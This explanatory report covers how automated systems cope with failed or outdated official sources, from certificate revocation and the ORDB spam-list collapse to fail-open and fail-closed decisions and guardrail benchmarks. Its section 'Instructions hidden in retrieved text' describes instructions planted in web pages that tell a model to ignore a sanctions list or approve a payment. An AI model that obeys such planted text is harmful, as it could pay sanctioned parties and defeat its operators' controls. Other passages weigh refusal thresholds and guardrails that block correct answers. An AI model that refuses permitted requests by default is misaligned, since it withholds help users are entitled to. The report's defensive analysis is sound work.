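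Live checks were also slow, and they let the authority see which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, ended its service on August 6, 2025, and gave privacy as its main reason (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year.

Browsers increasingly use lists stored on the user's device to check for revoked certificates. An attacker can block a live check at the moment of the attack, but to keep a revocation off a stored list, he has to block every update after the revocation. Chrome receives a daily list of selected revocations, which Mozilla put at about 1% of the total in 2025. Firefox stores a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours.

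In October 2026 a researcher found that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, a certificate authority, were trivially easy to guess. One was the number 4. Anyone who worked out such a key could have issued a certificate for any website. Chrome blocked the eight keys that evening and Firefox a few hours later, according to Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. Most other software, including Python and many versions of the download tool curl, does not check for revocation by default.

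An AI system that fetches a sanctions list or travel warning with such a tool could therefore accept a forged website that a browser would reject. This is slowly improving. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* that the version of curl in Ubuntu 26.10, a Linux operating system, checks certificates against a local list refreshed every six hours. Until the list has downloaded for the first time, curl still accepts revoked certificates.

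### Certificates that expire within days

The industry's other answer is to make certificates expire so soon that revocation matters less. A browser needs only a clock to see that a certificate has expired, so an attacker has no check to block. In April 2025 the certificate authorities in the CA/Browser Forum voted 25 to 0, with five abstentions, to shorten the maximum lifetime in steps, and all four browser makers that voted agreed. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argued that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued and becomes less reliable as time passes. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* gives the dates for each step.

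| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Some authorities already go well below these limits. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days by default, and it plans to cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Since January 2026, any customer has also been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days (McPherrin 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Authorities don't have to revoke certificates that last seven days or less.

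Short certificate lifetimes leave little time to repair a failed renewal. Ristić (2026) points out in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that if a website tries to renew a seven-day certificate on the fourth day and the renewal fails, its staff have three days to fix it, or about one if it fails on a weekend.

A payment agent could use the same idea by letting each supplier's approval lapse after, say, an hour and requiring a successful check of the sanctions list before paying that supplier again. Anyone who blocked the agent's access to the list would then stop the payments instead of getting a listed supplier paid. The company would have to accept that a long outage would also stop its legitimate payments.

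Chrome makes the opposite choice for another list. It requires new certificates to appear in public logs and keeps a list of the logs it accepts. If its copy of that list is 70 days old, Chrome stops enforcing the requirement, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. An Apple device does the same after 60 days without confirming that it has the latest version, according to a reply to Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*. Because logs are added and retired over time, a browser that enforced an old list forever would eventually reject many legitimate websites.

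### The spam list that blocked everyone

The Open Relay Database (ORDB) listed mail servers that would forward messages from anybody, which made them useful to spammers. A receiving mail server could look up each sending server's address in ORDB and reject mail from those listed. Danish volunteers ran the database, which contained about 225,000 servers, according to Redmond Magazine's *Open relay database ceases as spammers evolve* (2006). The volunteers closed the list on December 18, 2006, when spammers had largely moved on to other methods, such as sending mail from infected computers. That day SANS Internet Storm Center's *ORDB Shutting down* (2006) urged mail administrators to stop using it.

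Many administrators left their mail servers querying ORDB after it shut down, and for 15 months they had little reason to notice. The queries timed out, and servers set to accept mail when a lookup failed let the messages through. Then, on March 25, 2008, ORDB began reporting every address as listed, and the servers that still consulted it rejected all incoming mail. Siles (2008), in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, shows a rejected message from one of Gmail's servers and notes that many spam filters used ORDB by default. In *emails in jeopardy*, a warning to a mailing list, the administrator Aarnio (2008) counted about a dozen domains that were bouncing mail because of ORDB. Nobody seems to have counted all the domains affected.

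Siles did not know why ORDB had changed its answers. According to the rejection message, the service had shut down and administrators should remove it, so perhaps its owners wanted to force the last users off.

In 2006 one of ORDB's operators predicted that the closure would not bring people more spam, because so few relied on ORDB alone. The forecast was reasonable, but it overlooked the risk of blocking legitimate mail. If a mail server rejects every message that any of its lists flags, a single faulty list that flags everything will block all mail, however many other lists the server uses.

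Failing open had protected these servers while ORDB was not responding, but it could not protect them from a wrong answer. Their operators could have caught the error by regularly looking up an address they knew to be harmless. An AI system can test its sources in the same way. If a sanctions service reports that the company's own name is on the list, the agent should stop relying on that service and alert someone.

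### When to refuse without an answer

Suppose a system cannot reach its list and has to decide whether to go ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the item is listed, *M* the harm of allowing a listed item and *B* the harm of blocking an unlisted one. If the system allows the action, the expected harm is *pM*. If it refuses, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*B*. It should therefore refuse when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*M* + *B*).

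The table applies this to two payments and two questions about medicines. All the numbers are illustrative, with harms in dollars for the payments and arbitrary points for the medicines.

| Case | *p* | *M* | *B* | Refuse if *p* is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new supplier that nobody has checked | 1 in 1,000 | $400,000 | $100 | 1 in 4,001 | Refuse |
| Payment to a supplier checked an hour ago | 1 in 10 million | $400,000 | $100 | 1 in 4,001 | Allow |
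| Missed dose of a blood pressure tablet that may contain a slow-acting contaminant | 1 in 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 in 6 | Answer |
| Use of eye drops that may contain dangerous bacteria | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 201 | Refuse |

Paying the new supplier has an expected cost of $400, while refusing costs just under $100. For the tablets, refusing is more dangerous because the patient may stop taking a drug she needs. The eye drops are just as likely to have been recalled, but refusing is safer because one bad bottle could blind someone. A company that applies a single policy to all "health questions" when its recall data is unavailable will get one of these two cases wrong.

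The estimates can be rough. In the tablet case, *p* would have to be more than 80 times higher before refusing made sense. The eye drop case is much closer to the threshold, so a company should estimate those numbers more carefully.

The second payment shows a limit of the formula, since paying a listed person is illegal even if they seemed unlikely to be on the list. A company shouldn't let its agent take a small risk of breaking the law to avoid a $100 late fee unless its lawyers have approved that in advance.

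The same reasoning explains why certificate authorities fail closed while browsers fail open. Before issuing a certificate, an authority looks up the website's domain records, which may carry signatures. Since March 15, 2026, the CA/Browser Forum has forbidden authorities to treat an error in checking those signatures as permission to issue. An applicant can usually try again later, so *B* is small, while a certificate issued to an impostor might work for months. Blocking a page in a browser harms honest users more than delaying a certificate does, because they want the page now.

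*p* should be the chance that the item is listed *given that the check has failed*, which may be far higher than the usual chance if somebody can make the check fail. Suppose one certificate in 1,000 is revoked, 1% of checks fail by accident, and anyone using a revoked certificate always blocks the check. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 fail because of an attacker and about 999 fail by accident. The chance that a failed check concerns a revoked certificate is then 100 in 1,099, or about 9%, compared with 0.1% for all checks.

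A supplier may control the document that a payment agent uses to check who owns the supplier, though it could hardly take down the US Treasury's website to hide its own listing. If the ownership document disappears shortly before a payment, the agent should be more suspicious of that supplier than of an average one.

### Waiting and asking a person

As a third option, most systems can hold the action and ask someone. Let *D* be the cost of asking, including the wait and the person's time. If the person always finds the right answer, asking is best when *D* is less than both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*B*. For the new supplier, with an illustrative *D* of $20, asking is best whenever *p* is between 0.005% and 80%, which covers nearly every case in which the agent has real doubt.

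When an agent cannot reach or trust an official list and hands the decision to a person, that person needs a way to check what is on the list, such as a recent saved copy or a phone number for the issuing body. Otherwise the person has to guess instead of the agent.

For the tablets, the assistant should answer and mention that it couldn't check for recalls, because the expected harm of answering is 0.01 points and the patient might miss another dose while she waits. For the eye drops, it should tell her not to use them until a pharmacist has checked the bottle. If a medicine is urgent, a delay can do as much harm as a refusal, so the assistant should send the patient to emergency care rather than leave her waiting for a reply.

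Holding an action also makes mistakes easier to undo. The Gmail message in Siles's example came back as a permanent failure, so the sender would have had to send it again. A mail server can instead defer a message, and the sending server then keeps trying for a while. If the servers that used ORDB had deferred doubtful mail, much of it would have arrived once their administrators removed the list.

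### Forged notices and altered lists

An attacker might forge an e-mail announcing that a supplier is off the sanctions list, or change the list on a vendor's server. The agent can easily guard against the forged e-mail by treating every notice as a reason to fetch the official list, not as a change to it. If the official website is down, as it may be in a real emergency, the agent can hold the affected payments until the site is back.

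**Signed lists** protect against changes made between the issuing body and the user. The issuing body uses its private key to calculate a signature from the list's contents, and anyone with its public key can check that the signature matches the list. If a vendor or an intruder changes even one name, the signature no longer matches.

A valid signature doesn't show that a list is current. ImperialViolet describes how an attacker can save a signed "good" answer issued before a revocation and keep presenting it until it expires. A signed list therefore also needs a version number and a short expiry date. A signature also doesn't help if the private key is as easy to guess as eMudhra's, or if the agency publishes something false, as the CDC did about autism.

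Publishers can also sign genuine lists with the wrong key. In June 2025 Mozilla's monitoring found that eMudhra had done this with six revocation lists, so software that checked the signatures would have rejected them, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025). No website certificates depended on those lists. If an urgent drug recall were signed with the wrong key, an assistant that rejected it would ignore a true warning until someone signed it again. When a new warning has a bad signature, it would be better for the assistant to alert a person at once and meanwhile tell users that an unconfirmed warning exists.

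**A second source** makes forgery harder because the attacker has to corrupt both. Certificate authorities must now check a website from several places on the internet before they issue a certificate, so that an attacker who diverts traffic in one place can't fool them. Feisty Duck's *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* dates this requirement from March 2025 and the obligation to act on discrepancies from September 2025. An AI system could download a list over two separate networks, or compare a vendor's copy with the issuing body's.

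If an assistant must wait for two sources to agree, it can't warn people until the slower one publishes. An assistant that waited for both the company's announcement and the FDA's report could fail to warn people about contaminated eye drops for weeks. It makes more sense to issue a warning when one official source reports the danger and to require two before withdrawing it. The sources must also be independent, since two vendors that copy the same file will repeat the same error.

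**Holding back unusually large updates** protects against an accident like ORDB's. A company might let its software apply up to 50 changes at once and ask a person to approve anything larger. The software would then have applied the Treasury's 16 additions of September 17, 2026, automatically, but held its 84 removals in July for approval. A forger who deletes a single name would not trigger the limit.

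Real emergencies can also produce large updates. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw exposed the private keys of many web servers, and their owners had a very large number of certificates revoked as a precaution. A rule that held back large updates would have delayed those revocations when stolen keys were most likely to be in use. At MidFirst Bank, even a two-hour review of the new listings would have come too late to stop the first payment.

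The company can avoid much of this by acting on the update provisionally while someone reviews it. It would immediately hold payments to newly listed suppliers and keep holding payments to newly removed ones. A corrupt update would then delay some payments for two hours but would not cause the company to pay anyone it shouldn't. The reviewer has to be available at night and on weekends, which may be the largest cost for a small company.

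### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Language models add a danger that browsers and mail servers didn't have. An ordinary program compares names with a list, but a model reads the whole page, where somebody may have planted an instruction to ignore the list or approve a payment. The model may obey because it receives instructions and information as the same kind of text.

Software that looks for such sentences is not yet reliable. Ristić summarizes a test of open-source detectors on 629 attacks hidden in the results that tools return to a model, and on 97 harmless results. One of the best detectors caught only about 51% of the attacks, and one from Meta caught about 1%. The better detector also flagged about 2% of the harmless results. At that rate it would block roughly one genuine notice in 50, though 97 results are too few for a precise figure.

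A stronger defense is to keep the page away from any model that can act. For a travel warning, ordinary code can extract the country, level and date, reject anything that doesn't fit the expected format, and pass only those three values to the booking assistant, so a planted sentence would never reach it. This works less well for a medical guideline, where the advice is in the sentences themselves. A separate model with no access to payments or records could read the guideline and answer a fixed set of questions about it, but a planted sentence could still make those answers wrong.

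This approach loses detail, such as Britain's instruction in January 2026 to shelter in place in Venezuela. In an emergency, an agency may also publish a notice in a new format that the code can't read. The system should then show the notice to a person immediately, because if it treated an unreadable page as "no change", it would fail open just when the agency had something urgent to announce.

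## Guardrail models that read the current policy

Many companies run a second model, called a guardrail model, alongside their assistant. It checks each request or draft answer and blocks those that break the rules. If a rule depends on an outside source, the guardrail model, like the assistant, needs the current version of that source.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Older guardrail models are classifiers trained to sort text into categories their developers chose, such as violence and fraud. To forbid something outside those categories, the developers have to label new examples and retrain the model. *LPG* (2026), which describes a newer kind of guardrail, notes that companies' rules change faster than any retraining cycle.

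A policy-reading guardrail instead receives the rules as text with every request. A health company might give it the rule "Do not advise anyone to use a product that a current recall notice tells people to stop using", followed by the notices. When the FDA warns people about contaminated eye drops, the company adds the notice rather than retraining the model, and the guardrail can block the next draft answer that explains how many drops to take.

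However, for every request, the model has to read a policy that may be long and find the relevant clauses. If the rule is only a list of names, ordinary code is faster and more dependable. A guardrail model is more useful for questions of judgment, such as whether an answer amounts to advising someone to use a product.

### Training a model to read the rule

A model can receive a policy and still ignore it, as models sometimes do with a medical guideline that contradicts their memory. If every training example that shows a weapon is labeled "unsafe", the model can learn to flag weapons without reading the rules. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this in a guardrail for text and images at the Chinese company Ant Group.

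The researchers took labeled examples and edited the rules that applied to them, for instance by widening or narrowing a rule, adding an exemption or requiring evidence of intent. They then relabeled each example under the edited rule. An unsafe example became safe if the edit exempted it, and a safe one became unsafe if a widened rule now covered it. Other edits left the label unchanged, so the model could not simply learn to reverse its answer whenever a rule looked unusual.

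The researchers also varied the policy, giving the model all the rules, a few of them or a single irrelevant one. In some versions, they merged rules or changed their titles. Another model wrote rules outside the usual categories, such as limits on financial advice.

SingGuard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", then can go through the rules one by one before giving a final answer. After the first stage of training, it tended to use this reasoning to defend its first answer. In the second stage, the researchers therefore rewarded the final answer but left the first answer out of the training update, which made it easier for the reasoning to overturn the first answer.

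The test used 2,000 examples, 500 for each kind of rule change. The table compares SingGuard, using its full reasoning, with two general-purpose models.

| Change to the rules | Correct decision | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule forbids something harmless under the old rules | Block | 38.0% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| The old rule goes and a new one forbids the same example | Block | 52.4% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
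| The old rule goes and nothing replaces it | Allow | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| A new rule does not apply to a harmless example | Allow | 94.4% | 93.2% | 91.6% |

SingGuard was much better than the general models at enforcing new rules, but it still let through 43% of newly forbidden examples. It was slightly worse than they were at allowing examples after the rule against them was removed.

The table also shows that the old rules still affected SingGuard. It enforced a new rule 19 percentage points less often if the example had been harmless under the old rules, and it allowed permitted examples 19 points less often if an old rule had forbidden them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these gaps were 14 and 21 points. The training therefore seems to have taught SingGuard to apply new rules without reducing the influence of the old ones. Some of the gap may have another cause, since the groups contain different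 examples.

Full reasoning took 7.28 seconds per example and averaged 74.2% accuracy. A mode that reasons only when the model has low confidence in its first answer took 0.67 seconds and averaged 73.8%.

### One image under several policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the content stays the same and only the rules change. The test, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 2,000 prompts, each pairing an image with seven policies on subjects such as nudity, violence and privacy. A policy for medical education may allow a picture of a naked body that a policy for families blocks. For 262 of the images, the correct decision is "allow" under some policies and "block" under others.

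To label the prompts, three models listed facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a majority vote settled each fact. Ordinary code then applied the policies to those facts, so the correct decision for an image can change only if a rule changes.

The benchmark's main measure, the policy shift score, uses pairs of prompts with the same image but opposite correct decisions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right on both prompts. A model that blocks everything would therefore score zero, despite being right on about half of the prompts. Random guessing would score about 25%, ignoring the extra requirement to name the category violated.

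| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

Song and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen models and four other existing guardrails. All six existing guardrails scored 10.5% or less, well below a coin flip, so they must usually have given the same decision under both policies, based on the image and largely regardless of the rules.

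The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs of this kind. Its accuracy was 86.3% on policies from the same family as its training policies but 69.9% on held-back policies, where Gemini reached 78.3% and people reached 90%. PolicyShiftGuard still had a better policy shift score than Gemini on the held-back policies, 70.4% against 55.9%, and it answered in about 0.16 seconds, compared with six for Gemini. The held-back results are the most relevant to a company whose rules follow an official source, because it will often give its guardrail text that the model's developers never saw.

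### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

Official sources are full of exceptions, such as OFAC's licenses for payments that its sanctions would otherwise forbid. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested whether models can apply rules that depend on one another. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot:

- The easiest policy has about 16 independent rules.
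- The intermediate one adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all.
- The hardest has about 33 rules and restates the policy in an invented vocabulary, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about subjects such as privacy or fraud.

The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually about six. The table shows how often five of the tested models got the whole set right.

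| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Six other frontier models, from Kimi, DeepSeek, Doubao, Hunyuan, Qwen and GLM, got between 6.1% and 12.5% of the hardest cases right. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a guardrail that OpenAI designed to read policies.

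These scores make the models look worse than they are, because misjudging a single rule fails the whole case. Of all the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on 10.3% at the easiest level and 30.8% at the hardest. The answer key may also contain mistakes. If 1% of its labels were wrong, about 28% of the 33-rule policies would have at least one wrong label. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on this task.

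With independent rules, models often reacted to keywords. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat the chatbot as endorsing a claim it had only quoted or denied. When rules had exceptions, models applied them too readily, after spotting a phrase that resembled the exception's condition. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a conditional rule in ordinary language but failed when the same rule used invented terms. This suggests that familiar words had helped it, though the policies in invented terms were also longer.

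Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant context already gathered, raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score from 2.0% to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions, but to only 8.0% with the invented vocabulary. The number of rules may not be the main obstacle. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a newer guardrail with 8 billion parameters named the complete set in 77.1% of cases on the paper's own test, and in 77.2% of the cases with 51 to 100 rules.

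### A benchmark built from regulations

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from 17 official documents on AI, including laws, drafts and guidelines, from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted the rules from each article in the original language, and models then wrote about 51,000 requests and answers that break or respect them.

The researchers scored guardrails by F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On violations disguised as professional or bureaucratic requests, their own BabelGuard-7B scored 0.90 and a smaller version of GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 0.84. Two fixed-category guardrails, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored 0.27 and 0.08.

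The comparison is uneven because the two leading models received the relevant rule with each request and the fixed-category models did not. Some rules, such as those against deploying an AI system without the required oversight, probably match none of a typical classifier's categories. The fixed-category models' low scores therefore show what a guardrail misses without the policy, rather than how well it reads one. BabelGuard had also trained on other examples from the same benchmark. Even when given the rule, the two leading models caught less than half of the violations in chatbots' answers.

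Zhao and colleagues designed BabelSafe for incremental updates. Every example belongs to a rule, so when a law changes, they can revise the affected rules, generate new examples for those and keep the rest. But their published scores all refer to one set of source versions, so the scores don't measure how well a guardrail handles an update.

When the researchers repeated the extraction on unchanged documents in five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. At that rate, about three rules in a policy of 200 would change meaning even though the source text had not. A company that uses a model to turn regulations into guardrail rules should therefore run it only on the articles that have changed.

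### Releasing a new version

A small edit to a policy can change many decisions at once. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a prompt edit that removed a firm reminder of the policy. The rate of policy violations in an automatic test rose from 0.00 to 0.12, and the developers reversed the edit.

A company can go back to an old policy only if it has kept that version. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a system that treats the policy version, the time and a snapshot of the source as part of each decision, so the company can rerun an old request under the rules that applied at the time. The system also distinguishes the date a legal source becomes available from the date it applies. This matters for documents like the lung cancer staging manual, which doctors could read about before it took effect.

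Before a new version goes live, the company can run it on a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the model, the prompt or a large part of the document collection changes. VeriWeave's method lists the cases that the new version would newly allow, deny or send for review. Reading that list is often a better check than rereading the edited text. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) advises companies to judge each kind of risk separately, because a better overall score can hide a decline in one dangerous category.

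The next step is often "shadow mode", in which the new version processes real requests and records its decisions but blocks nothing. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses this period to find legitimate requests that its policy had failed to cover. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study on robots and similar systems, isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected in upgrades and shadow mode caught the other 40%.

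Shadow mode suits changes to a rule's wording, but a new name on a sanctions list needs to take effect as soon as the update passes a check for corruption.

Restoring an earlier version of the policy has a similar problem. If a company goes back to last week's policy because the new wording blocks too much, it may also bring back last week's recall notices, and its assistant would again explain how to use contaminated eye drops. The company should give the wording and the copy of the outside source separate version numbers, so that it can restore the old wording and keep the copy current.

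Software can also fall back on an old version without anyone choosing to. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a server that fails to load a new policy keeps using the last one that worked. This prevents an outage, but the old policy still needs a limit on its age. The system also shows administrators the version they have saved and the version it is enforcing, so they can see when a change has not yet taken effect.

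### Measuring the change between versions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much a system's behavior changes between versions. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or sending the request to a person. The drift from one version to the next is

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

In practice, this is the share of test requests whose outcome changes. The table shows invented results for 1,000 requests to a health assistant.

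| Outcome under the old version | New version answers | New version refuses | New version asks a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 880 | 12 | 8 | 900 |
| Refuse | 15 | 55 | 0 | 70 |
| Ask a person | 5 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 67 | 33 | 1,000 |

The outcome changed for 12 + 8 + 15 + 5 = 40 requests, so *D* is 4%. A company that compared only the totals would see 900 answers both times and might conclude that almost nothing had changed. Drift isn't necessarily bad, since a recall may have required the 12 new refusals, but somebody should look at all 40 cases.

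Some of the 40 changes may be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request. The company can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on ten requests, roughly ten of the changes may have nothing to do with the new policy.

The measure misses any change in what an answer says. Suppose 20 of the 880 requests that both versions answered come from patients like the 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure, and the new policy adopts the 2025 guideline. The correct advice for all 20 is now to take a drug as well as change their habits. *D* is 4% whether the update works and they all get this advice or it fails and they all get the old advice, because both versions answered their requests. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend scoring answers for correctness as well as measuring drift.

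An average over 1,000 requests can also hide a serious change on a rare subject. If only five requests concern eye drops, reversing all five decisions adds half a percentage point to *D*.

For each update, the company should therefore add test cases about the rule that changed. The four kinds of rule change in the SingGuard test are a good pattern to follow. For the booking assistant and the American travel warnings of 2026, they might look like this:

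| Request | Correct decision with the January list | Correct decision with the June list |
|---|---|---|
| Tour of Uganda | Sell | Refuse |
| Flight to Caracas | Refuse | Sell |
| Hotel in San Cristóbal | Refuse | Refuse |
| Flight to a Level 1 country | Sell | Sell |

As in PolicyShiftBench, the guardrail should get credit only if it is right with both lists. A guardrail that ignores the list will fail on Uganda and Caracas because it will make the same decision with both lists.

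### A perfect reading of the wrong policy

All of these benchmarks count a decision as correct if it matches the policy in the prompt. They don't test whether that policy is current or comes from the right body.

Suppose that on August 11, 2026, a company had loaded the President's new vaccine list as "the official schedule" and told its guardrail to block any answer that contradicted it. If the assistant then correctly told a mother that the flu vaccine was routine on the federal schedule in force, the guardrail would have followed its policy and blocked the answer, because the flu vaccine wasn't on the President's list.

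A guardrail that relied more on its memory of the longer schedule might have let the answer through. Guardrails lose this accidental protection as they get better at following the policy text, so a company has to check that text more carefully. This isn't a reason to prefer models that rely on memory, because they would also fail to apply correct updates.

Ordinary code can do part of this by rejecting any schedule not marked "in force" before the text reaches the model. Without this check, a guardrail would enforce the draft Turkish bill and the Brazilian proposal among BabelSafe's sources as if they were law. But a person still has to record the status correctly, which in the vaccine case meant reading a court order.

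The policy also has to contain the rules themselves. *SingGuard* warns that ambiguous or incomplete policies can lead to inconsistent decisions. A guardrail model given only the sentence "Follow current medical guidance" has to rely on whatever version of that guidance it learned in training.
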